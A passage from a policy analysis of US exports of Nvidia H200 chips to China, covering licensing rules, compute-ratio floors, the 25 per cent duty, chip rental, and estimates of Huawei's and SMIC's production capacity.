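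Local politics explains much of the waste. Provincial governments wanted investment and growth, so they subsidised data centres without asking who would use them. Shan Zhiguang, a director at China's State Information Centre, warned in April 2024 that demand for computing power was still limited because there were too few popular applications, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). Many of the sites were also in the wrong place. Beijing had encouraged building in the west, where solar power can cost less than half as much as in parts of the east, but the cables there are poor and most users live near the coast, so responses are slow. The Strategist found that some western centres were running at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, against a government target of more than 60 per cent.

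The idle centres show that China has spare power and buildings, but their operators lacked customers, good network connections and skilled staff as well as chips. A shipment of H200s would not have helped a badly planned centre in Guizhou that was meant to serve users in Shanghai, but it might have filled one that trained models, since training does not require real-time responses.

The gluts of 2024 and early 2025 are also weak evidence about late 2026. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese companies faced growing demand for AI computing power. Even in 2025, TechSpot noted that some capacity was unused while the chips developers wanted were in short supply. The restrictors' example holds best for Alibaba or DeepSeek, which already have engineers and customers, and worst for a provincial government that has only a building.

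### Compounding

Compute bought this year may also lead to more compute later. Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, describes how more chips make better AI products, which bring in more revenue, which the company then spends on research and development. That research also needs chips. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research rather than for training the models it released or running them for customers.

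The Institute for Progress adds that developers increasingly use AI systems to do AI research. A company with more chips can run more of these systems, or let each one work longer on a problem, and so improve its next model sooner.

An early advantage in compute grows relative to a rival's only if it lets the leader expand faster. If one company has 30 units of compute, another has 20, and both expand by 50 per cent a year, the first will always have one and a half times as much as the second. If the first company's size lets it expand by 60 per cent a year instead, it will have about twice as much after five years. The compounding argument depends on the second case, but nobody has measured how much faster a company improves for having more compute than its rivals.

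The argument also applies less neatly to China than to the United States. An American company can spend its revenue on more chips, but a Chinese company under export controls mostly cannot. A single shipment would give the Chinese company better models, more customers and more experienced researchers, but it could not turn those gains into more chips unless sales were regular. A seller worried about compounding therefore has more to fear from a dependable supply than from one large order, yet the plan to make China dependent requires a dependable supply.

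Huang answers that clever programming matters more than hardware. He told Patel that most advances in AI came from better algorithms, and that Chinese researchers have found very good ones because they are short of compute. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* objects that inventing algorithms takes compute too, since researchers have to test their ideas by training models.

DeepSeek's success gives Huang's argument some support. By his own estimate, the best American models were only about six months ahead in December 2025, even though the United States had at least ten times as much compute. Competitors can read one another's papers and copy what works, which keeps such leads short. A lead in compute may matter more after a model is finished, when a company with ten times as many chips can serve roughly ten times as many users or run ten times as many AI agents.

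### The testimony of Chinese developers

Chinese executives and officials have often said they do not have enough chips. Smith and Burack quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to McGuire, DeepSeek repeated the point in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Michael Horowitz writes in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that China's premier, Li Qiang, has also named the lack of Nvidia's chips as a limit on the country's AI.

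DeepSeek also tried training a model on Chinese chips. Smith and Burack report that the company delayed the model because of "persistent technical issues" with the chips, which were less stable than Nvidia's, exchanged data more slowly and came with worse software. The delay is stronger evidence for restricting than a statement would be, because DeepSeek lost time and had good reason to want the Chinese chips to work.

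These statements need some discounting, because a company that wants permission to import chips will stress how badly it needs them, and one whose model falls behind can blame a shortage. People in China are also actively debating whether to buy. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp there that wants to import the best available chips because it regards access to advanced compute as the greatest barrier to Chinese AI. Its members are trying to win that debate when they describe the shortage. Still, these companies also rent American chips abroad, at some expense and trouble, which they would be unlikely to do if they had enough at home.

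Liang's remark complicates the compounding argument. If money has never been a problem for DeepSeek, the extra revenue from better products would not help it much. More chips would help such a company through research and experience instead. The revenue would matter more to smaller developers, and to any company that could use it to outbid others for the chips already in the country.

The Chinese government evidently weighs the shortage differently from the developers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. McGuire had attributed Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 to bargaining for a better chip. That explanation is less convincing for the H200, which is much better than the H20. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now to reduce its reliance on American technology, and it could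 make that choice even if the shortage were severe.

### Rivals for American cloud and model companies

Alibaba could use imported AI chips to compete with Amazon in foreign cloud markets. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. American cloud companies therefore had the foreign market for AI computing largely to themselves. He expects that to change if chip exports continue. Chinese companies could offer developing countries subsidised data centres as an addition to China's Belt and Road programme.

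This is in tension with the claim that China is desperate for chips, because a country with a severe shortage would presumably use any new ones at home. The Institute for Progress treats large Chinese cloud sales abroad as a worst case that would require chip exports to China to exceed the country's own demand. McGuire responds that Nvidia's chips could replace Huawei's within China, freeing Huawei's for export. Chinese companies could also rent H200s to foreign customers, since they are reportedly required to keep most of those chips outside mainland China.

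Exports also strengthen the competitors of American model developers. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) cites a count in which 100 of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024 had been trained on American hardware. The article contrasts Nvidia chips, which can run any company's models, with Huawei's 5G equipment, which requires Huawei's software. Selling a chip therefore does not commit the buyer to an American model. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the world's most popular family of open models, and many Western companies with American chips use Chinese models.

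Even Dean Ball, a supporter of exports and the main drafter of Trump's executive order on exporting American AI technology, has conceded that the United States might subsidise data centres abroad and then find them running Chinese models. He wants American developers, chipmakers and data-centre operators to build and run such projects together, so that the chips come with American models.

ChinaTalk reviewed the layers of the American AI industry and found that only Nvidia and AMD gain commercially from chip exports to China. But Huang asked Patel to acknowledge that "any marginal sales for the American technology industry is beneficial". The US government also collects a 25 per cent tariff on H200s that pass through the country on their way to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products in China in the quarter to October 2026, so the tariff would come to about $600 million at most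 for that quarter.

The damage to American model companies is also smaller than one would estimate by simply counting rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they have no customers there to lose. They compete with Chinese models in other countries and at home, where cheap open models reduce their revenue but save money for every American business that builds on one. A government concerned with the whole economy should count both the loss and the savings. The savings would be less likely to make up for the loss if the models were dangerous, or if American developers needed the lost revenue to stay ahead.

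AI Frontiers proposes renting chips to foreign customers instead of selling them. The owner keeps earning, can check who the customers are and can stop a training run it considers dangerous. The rival's own spare power and buildings stay idle, as they do with chips rented in Malaysia. However, chips in American data centres use scarce American electricity. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the remote-access rule of November 2026 also requires overseas data centres with Chinese customers to identify their end users.

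### The same factories and memory

TSMC makes both Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on its 4-nanometre production lines. The chips also need much of the same high-bandwidth memory and the same plants to package memory and processor together. The Institute for Progress argues that if suppliers cannot expand quickly, each batch of Hopper chips for China means fewer Blackwell chips for the United States and its allies. Smith and Burack make the same point by quoting Huang's remark that "everything is sold out", which Nvidia later tried to take back.

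According to Mowshowitz, Huang says that Nvidia does not raise its prices when demand goes up and fills orders on a first-come, first-served basis. If so, a large Chinese order would not change the price, but American customers who ordered later would wait longer for their chips.

Huang has two answers. He told Patel that American AI developers hear about Nvidia's new products first and get the first chance to buy them. That protects them when a new generation comes out, but it is hard to reconcile with a first-come, first-served policy. He also said that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years, because suppliers expand once they are sure of the demand. If so, Chinese orders could eventually help American buyers by giving memory makers another reason to build factories, but Chinese and American buyers would still compete for the same supply for the first two or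 three years.

A third answer follows from Huang's remarks about energy. If American companies are short of power, they may be unable to use all the chips they could buy. Selling ten units of chips that nobody in the United States can power would take nothing from American users, but those units would still raise output by half in the rival country, which has power to spare. The American power shortage therefore reduces what the United States gives up by selling without reducing what the rival gains.

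The materials in the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong could have made about 300,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B300s, with at least as much total computing power. Each B300 has two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, where the H200 has one, and about twice as much memory. The exchange would not have been exact, since the two chips use different versions of the memory and Nvidia may have had Hopper parts left over. Competition for the production lines should also ease as Nvidia moves its newest designs to a more advanced process. Nvidia could still sell the stored chips elsewhere, but as of early November they had taken up factory capacity and memory during a shortage without adding to either country's compute.

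## The case for limited sales: older chips and capped quantities

Phillips-Robins argued in December 2025 that the number of chips sold matters far more than which model is sold, because a few thousand H200s would hardly change China's AI industry but several million could transform it. If Washington approved a couple of hundred thousand, he wrote, the buyers would benefit but the United States would probably keep a large lead in compute. He cited an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than 2 million in a year if there were no limit. That would cut the American lead from more than 10:1 to between 5:1 and 1.2:1.

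Supporters of limited sales hope to keep some Chinese developers on Nvidia's software without giving up most of that lead. They disagree about how to set the limit.

### A time lag, a matching chip or a compute ratio

In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick defended sales of the H20 by calling it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, according to The Hill's *Selling US-made AI chips to China sacrifices America's global standing*. The Trump administration later reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art, as Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) noted in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Both approaches set the limit by how far the exported chip trails Nvidia's best.

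A buyer with spare electricity can make up for an 18-month lag by buying twice as many chips. At the rate Nvidia has been improving its chips, one that is 18 months older does about half as much work.

A limit based on a time lag also doesn't depend on what China can make for itself. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the H200's processing power about 32 per cent above that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's best chip, and its memory bandwidth (the speed at which it reads from memory) 50 per cent above. Huawei expects to improve its chips more slowly than Nvidia improves its own. A limit set 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip will therefore allow sales of chips that are further and further ahead of Huawei's.

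Lutnick also said that the United States should "keep one step ahead of what they can build", which would tie the limit to China's own chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan would set the limit slightly lower, at the performance of the latest chip that Chinese companies can buy at home in commercial quantities. Prototypes would not count, so Huawei could not raise the limit by building a few exceptional chips. Nvidia could compete with Huawei, but Chinese developers would not gain each time Nvidia improved its designs. Under this rule, Nvidia could not sell the H200 until Huawei matched it, which Huawei expects to do in late 2027.

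A minimum ratio of American to Chinese AI compute would limit how many chips China can buy, unlike a time lag or a matching rule. The US government would add up the AI compute in each country and allow exports only while the American total is at least a chosen multiple of the Chinese total.

Phillips-Robins and Tan present these ideas as a return to older policy. They write that until 2022, American officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration then set out to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips.

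### The January 2026 licensing rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of January 2026 limits both the quality and the quantity of exports. An eligible chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its memory. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Officials will review an application to export such chips case by case if the exporter certifies that:

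- the exports will not delay American customers' orders for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users;
- the combined processing performance of all the chips of that model shipped to China and Macau will be no more than half of what has gone to customers in the United States for use there;
- the chips are not for military use, and the buyer has secured its site and screens anyone who will use them remotely;
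- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test each shipment there, usually by taking a sample.

The laboratory test shows that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but not who will use it. Phillips-Robins expects the US government to struggle to stop chips changing hands inside China.

The condition on factory capacity looks strict. Hopper and Blackwell chips share production lines, so while chips are scarce, the condition read literally would let Nvidia sell China only the H200s it had already made. But the allowance for "normal lead times" gives officials room to allow more sales.

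The cap of one half counts American purchases since the chip first went on sale, so an H200 that an American company bought in 2024 still adds to what Nvidia may sell to China. Estimates of this allowance range from about 900,000 chips, according to the Center for a New American Security, to the 2 million that Phillips-Robins and Tan give as a maximum. The cap is easy to check, because Nvidia knows how many H200s it has sold to each country, but it isn't tied to either country's total compute. As American companies move on to newer chips, the H200 allowance will stop growing and matter less. If the government makes a Blackwell chip eligible, China will gain a second and probably much larger allowance.

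These limits have barely been tested. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing was refusing most deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

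Case-by-case review can hold sales well below the cap. The Commerce Department can specify how many chips a licence covers and when it expires, and can revoke it at any time. Phillips-Robins pointed to the Gulf states as a precedent. Trump promised them millions of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2025, but six months later the department had approved only 35,000.

Officials can also use this discretion to speed up sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. One of the bills before the Senate would let Congress review such licences, according to ABC News.

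### How the government collects its 25 per cent

When Trump announced the H200 sales, he said the government would receive 25 per cent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration taxes the chips as imports.

TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, and the laboratory test must also take place there. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips first. Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposes a 25 per cent duty on these imports. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses, so the duty falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules that out. A court might still decide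 that the duty is in effect an export tax.

The duty does not cap the number of chips sold. If Nvidia adds it to the price, Huawei's chips become more attractive, which makes it harder to keep Chinese developers on CUDA. If Nvidia pays it out of profit, it earns less from a Chinese customer than from an American one paying the same price, so it has a reason to serve the American customer first.

### The arithmetic of a compute floor

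Phillips-Robins and Tan think a cap of half of US sales is too generous. They estimate that the ratio is now between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 and suggest letting it fall slightly, to about 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, has proposed a stricter floor of 10 to 1. Exports would stop whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1 and could resume when it recovered.

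Suppose the seller's country has 10 units of compute and the rival has 1. Over the next year, the seller's country adds 10 units and the rival adds 1, each from its own supply, bringing the totals to 20 and 2. The table shows how exports would change this ratio if the seller made the exported chips with spare capacity and the rival's own production stayed the same.

| Units sold | Rival's total | Ratio | Corresponding limit |
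|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | Moolenaar's floor |
| 0.22 | 2.22 | 9 | Upper figure of Phillips-Robins and Tan |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 8 | Lower figure of Phillips-Robins and Tan |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | None of these proposals |
| 5 | 7 | 2.9 | Half of everything the seller's country added |

The largest permitted sale is the seller's total divided by the floor, minus what the rival already has. With a seller's total of 20, a floor of 8 and a rival that already has 2, the limit is 20 ÷ 8 − 2, or 0.5 units. If the exported chips would otherwise have gone to customers at home, the sale also reduces the seller's total, and the limit drops to about 0.44.

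Half a unit is a twentieth of what the seller's country added that year, but it increases what the rival added on its own by half, so even a fairly tight floor can allow sales that matter a great deal to the buyer. The last row shows what could happen if the government extended the January cap to every new American chip and China bought its full share.

Under a floor, the faster the rival's own production grows, the fewer chips the seller may export in later years. Suppose the seller exports 0.5 units, and the following year its country adds another 10 and the rival makes 1 more. The totals are then 30 and 3.5, the ratio is 8.6, and the seller may export another 0.25 units. If the rival makes 2 instead, the ratio falls to 6.7 and exports have to stop. So if Huawei expanded fast enough, it would have the Chinese market to itself just when supporters of sales would most want Nvidia to compete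 there. Chinese companies would also hesitate to build on a supply that Washington might cut off after each new estimate.

### Can anyone measure the ratio?

To calculate China's compute, analysts need to know how many chips it already has, how many its factories make, how many it imports or smuggles in, and how long the chips last. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output alone differ by a factor of four.

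The uncertainty has a large effect on permitted sales. If the United States has 100 units of compute, a ratio between 9 and 12 means China has between 8.3 and 11.1. A floor of 8 would then allow exports of 1.4 to 4.2 units, depending on the true ratio, and Moolenaar's floor would allow zero to 1.7.

Even legal shipments are hard to count. The 600,000 or so H200s stored in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, do not match Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October would equal fewer than 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales to China, or one of the figures is misleading.

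Analysts also have to decide whether to count the chips in a country or the chips its companies use. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on the banned Blackwell chips. An export lawyer suggested the training may have happened outside China. The investment bank Jefferies expects the remote-access rule of November 2026 to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Even the lower figure is more than four times annual Hopper sales to China at the October quarter's rate. The forecast may include sales to customers with no link to China, but it suggests a ratio based only on location would miss much of the compute that Chinese companies use.

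Moolenaar wants the US intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and that one wrong figure would affect a whole year of licences. More frequent estimates and small, short-term licences would limit the damage but would also make supply less dependable.

### Which mistake is worse?

Phillips-Robins and Tan say the government should choose a cautious ratio if it is more worried about underestimating China's progress, and a more generous one if it is more worried about blocking harmless sales by American companies.

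Selling too many chips is harder to correct than selling too few. The chips keep working for years after officials discover the mistake, and DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that it imported before the controls tightened in 2023. If officials allow too few sales, they can approve more the next year. Nvidia loses little in the meantime because it has plenty of other customers. The buyer may switch to Huawei permanently, but only if Huawei has chips to spare. While chips are scarce in both countries, it therefore seems better to risk selling too few. The case for caution would weaken if Huawei had large numbers of unsold chips.

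Some drawbacks of selling chips to China depend little on how many are sold. The United States has for years asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up Chinese business for the sake of shared security. Phillips-Robins warns that those governments may be less willing to do so once Nvidia is selling AI chips to China, even in small quantities. Without the Netherlands' help, Washington cannot keep ASML's chipmaking machines from Chinese factories.

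### Would anyone buy a chip no better than Huawei's?

A matching rule can only keep developers on CUDA if they still want the chips it allows. Demand for the H20 suggests they might. The H20 had much less computing power than Huawei's best chips, but Huang said Nvidia still lost billions of dollars in sales when Washington stopped its export. Customers wanted the H20 for its large, fast memory, Nvidia's software and a supply that Huawei could not match.

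The H20's mix of weak arithmetic and strong memory also shows how hard it is to define a chip that matches Huawei's. Officials would need separate limits for arithmetic, memory and the links between chips. If they limited only one, Nvidia could comply and still exceed Huawei on the others. The January rule would also block a new chip designed only for China, because it caps a chip's sales there at half its American sales, and this chip would have none.

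Demand for Nvidia's chips would weaken as Huawei's output and software improved. Nvidia would then be selling a chip as powerful as Huawei's, possibly with a 25 per cent duty, to companies whose government wants them to buy Chinese chips. A matching rule is therefore safest for the seller's country when the chips it allows are least likely to sell.

### Renting instead of exporting

AI Frontiers proposes renting chips out instead of selling them, an idea it credits to the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. Under their plan, the chips would stay in the United States or closely allied countries. Customers could use American models there without receiving the weights, so they could not retrain the models to remove safeguards. The government could also decide which countries' companies may rent, and AI Frontiers mentions excluding China as one possibility.

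Chinese companies can apparently already rent computing power in the United States. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security has held that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrowed that position for data centres abroad. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department had let Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips in the United States under both Biden and Trump. A large Chinese customer may therefore find it easier now to rent computing power in Virginia than in Malaysia.

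In the earlier example, if the seller's country rents the rival 1.5 of its 20 units, the ratio stays at 10 when chips are counted by location. It falls to 5.3 when they are counted by user, slightly lower than if the seller had exported 1.5 units made with spare capacity. But the seller can take the compute back in a crisis by ending the lease, so renting gives it lasting leverage, unlike exporting.

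That leverage does not extend to a model the customer has already copied off the cloud company's servers. A contract could forbid Chinese developers to remove the weights, but few would rent on those terms. The cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but it may not know what the model is for unless it inspects the customer's data. Chinese developers may also be unwilling to keep unreleased models on servers that American courts can reach, and those who accept close supervision are likely to be the ones with the least to hide.

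## Do exported chips add to the rival's supply or replace its own chips?

The compute floor calculation held Chinese chip production constant, however many chips Nvidia sold. People who favour sales want Nvidia to take orders away from Huawei, and they expect Chinese factories to make fewer chips as a result. The effect on production depends mainly on whether Huawei and its Chinese competitors already sell every chip they can make.

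Suppose Chinese factories can make 100 units of compute a year and customers in China want 150 at current prices. If Nvidia sells them another 30, the country gets 130, because other customers buy any Chinese chips that Nvidia's buyers give up. If customers want only 100, the total stays at 100 and Chinese chipmakers lose orders for 30. If they want 110, the sale adds 10 units and replaces 20.

Imports may reduce Huawei's earnings even when customers are waiting for its chips. It would sell just as many, but with a shorter queue it may have to charge less for each one. Lower earnings could slow its expansion in later years, but they would not change how many chips it can make this year.

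Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that Huawei admitted at its September conference that supply could not keep up with demand. A chipmaker has some reason to make its products sound popular, but independent estimates of how many chips Huawei can produce support the claim.

### What limits Chinese production

SMIC makes Huawei's processors without ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines. It has to print layers with the finest lines in several passes on older machines, which slows production and creates more chances for defects. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's supply of AI compute, compared SMIC with TSMC in a report it updated in September 2026. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, fits 224 million.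 Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly that twofold advantage until 2030.

Every factory also loses some of its output to defects, which fall at random on a wafer, the silicon disc that the factory cuts into dies. A single defect can ruin a die, so the yield, or share of good dies, falls exponentially with die area. It equals e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, a factory gets 70 per cent good dies when it makes a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, it would get only 12 per cent with dies of 800 square millimetres.

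By the same formula, the yield would be 18 per cent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C and 35 per cent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. SMIC's real yields may be quite different, but the comparison shows why Huawei would choose smaller dies for its 2026 chip, even with some loss of performance.

SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC. Huawei therefore cannot quickly fill an order that Nvidia loses unless it already has dies in stock.

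In 2024 and 2025, Huawei relied on dies made by TSMC. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million of them despite the export controls, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Each Huawei 910C chip uses two dies. SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 that Huawei would use up the stock within nine months, so its output in those years is weak evidence of what Chinese factories could sustain.

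High-bandwidth memory has since become a tighter limit in China than chip fabrication. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, of which Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before US controls on it took effect, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025.

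The Institute for Progress attributes the shortages of both processors and memory to export controls on chipmaking equipment, including the machines that print, etch and coat wafers. Huawei must also share SMIC's limited capacity. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon wants more of SMIC's wafers for its own AI chips and that demand for phone processors has grown.

An imported H200 avoids all these limits. It uses no SMIC wafers, and, as McGuire points out, it comes with six stacks of a type of memory that American rules forbid companies to sell to China separately. As long as memory is the bottleneck, importing H200s doesn't reduce the number of chips Huawei can make.

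### The H200 and Huawei's chips

Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a Hopper chip from 2022. The H200 has the same processor with better memory, so it also counts as one H100-equivalent.

| Chip | Processing power (H100-equivalents) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 141 |
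| Ascend 910C, Huawei's best in 2025 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 128 |
| Ascend 950PR, from early 2026 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 128 |
| Ascend 950DT, from late 2026 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 96 or 144 |

The H200's advantage over the 910C is smaller when measured per dollar. The Institute for Progress calculated that the H200 offers 16 per cent more processing power and 32 per cent more memory bandwidth per dollar, which implies that it costs about 14 per cent more. If Nvidia passed on the full 25 per cent American duty to buyers, the 910C would offer about 8 per cent more processing power per dollar on paper.

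In practice the H200 compares better with the 910C than the specifications suggest. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, rather than the 76 per cent implied by the specifications. On DeepSeek's figure, an H200 would do about 17 per cent more work per dollar than a 910C, even after the duty. That is a good reason to prefer the H200 for training, but the advantage is too small to make a company refuse Huawei's chips if it could get enough of them.

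Huawei designed the two versions of its 2026 chip around the memory shortage. The 950PR uses a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories already make in quantity. This version suits the first stage of inference, in which the chip processes the user's request. Huawei reserves its high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which is better at writing the answer, a stage that requires faster memory. The 950DT is the closest Chinese substitute for an H200 in inference, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them in 2026.

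A company that buys an H200 instead of one of these chips also raises China's total processing power, because an H200 has twice as much as either version of the 950. The total would stay the same only if each imported H200 displaced two 950s.

AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei now plans to launch its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027. That is three quarters earlier than the date the Institute for Progress and McGuire used. If Huawei doubles the 950's performance as planned, the 960 will match the H200's processing power. But Epoch AI expects SMIC to make it with the same process as the 950, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more of them. Each chip will then use more silicon, and we can't infer from the launch date how many Huawei can make.

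### Two forecasts from December 2025

As the Trump administration decided to allow H200 sales to China, the Institute for Progress estimated how much the sales would reduce the American lead in compute from chips made in 2026. In its baseline case, in which China imported and smuggled no chips, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China.

The range reflects a dispute about number formats. Nvidia's B300 calculates three times as fast with four-bit numbers as with eight-bit ones, but four-bit numbers are less precise, and developers had only begun to use them. The lead would be about 21 if developers kept to eight bits and 49 if they used four bits wherever their chips allowed it. The higher figure is probably somewhat too high, because the Institute for Progress assumed that Huawei's chips could not do four-bit calculations, and the Ascend 950 can.

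It then ran nine scenarios with Hopper exports. It started from a forecast of what Chinese companies would spend on Blackwell chips if they could buy them, and assumed that the same money would buy 70 per cent as much compute in H200s. It allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and for some smuggled Blackwell chips. In scenarios where suppliers could not expand, it reduced the American total to account for the Blackwell chips that factories would no longer make.

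With unlimited H200 sales, the American lead fell to between 1.3 and 4 times if developers used eight-bit numbers (the report's summary gives the lower figure as 1.2), and to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if they used four-bit ones. These wide ranges depend heavily on how much Chinese companies would spend, which nobody could observe while the chips were banned.

The Institute for Progress treated exported chips as an addition to Chinese production. For sales this large, the result barely depends on that assumption, because imports can replace at most the chips China makes itself, and it makes few compared with what it might buy. Suppose the United States gains 100 units of compute and China makes 4.8 itself, a ratio of 21. Exports that cut the ratio to 4 would bring China's total to 25, about 20 of them imported. If those imports replaced all of China's own production that year, China would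 still have about 20 units, and the ratio would be 5.

Replacement could matter more when sales are small. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold China fewer than 100,000 Hopper chips, with about a ninth of the processing power of Huawei's estimated output for the year. Huawei's customers could in principle have cancelled orders on that scale. But sales that small would change the compute ratio very little, whether or not they replaced Huawei chips.

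McGuire compared Huawei with Nvidia alone, and estimated that it would make 5 per cent as much compute in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures deliberately assume a generous case in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his median case Huawei makes half as many chips, and its compute falls from under 3 per cent of Nvidia's to 1 per cent. The percentage falls even though Huawei's chip output at least doubles each year, because he expected Nvidia to make 50 per cent more chips each year and to improve them much faster than Huawei.

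McGuire left out other chipmakers, and including them would probably widen the gap between the countries. By his rough calculation, Google's own AI chips would add 34 per cent to Nvidia's 2025 total, while Cambricon's would add 12 per cent to Huawei's.

### How many chips Huawei made

Forecasters disagreed widely about 2025, and some of them were far too low.

| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 |
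|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | 805,000 | – | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

The Commerce Department's figure was for all of China, yet Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone is four times as high. The two figures may cover different chips. Many of the chips Huawei finished in 2025 contained dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and an official asked what China can make might reasonably exclude those. McGuire also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the memory shortage would limit Huawei to between 200,000 and 300,000 finished chips. Huawei's stockpile evidently delayed that shortage by a year.

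In April 2026 Huang said that Huawei ships "millions" of chips, which was an exaggeration if he meant per year. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 in 2024, and with 800,000 more in 2025 the two-year total was about 1.3 million. More importantly, Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so its 2026 output is about a quarter of Nvidia's in number but less than a twenty-fifth in processing power.

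Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the memory available for each model:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, with slower memory that CXMT could supply;
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with foreign memory, mostly from the stockpile;
- 240,000 of the 950DT, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with smuggled memory.

Together these equal about 880,000 H100s, while Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output at 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share is at most 6 per cent. The estimate is partly a forecast, but it agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. It also fits an earlier Bloomberg report, published in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, that the company planned to roughly double production of its leading chip.

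About two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 compute depends on foreign memory, most of which it cannot easily replace. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The projection excludes chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which make up half of this year's number. Huawei's published plans include no more of these chips, but it could change those plans if the shortage continued. This year, Huawei's chips with Chinese memory of either kind equal roughly 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

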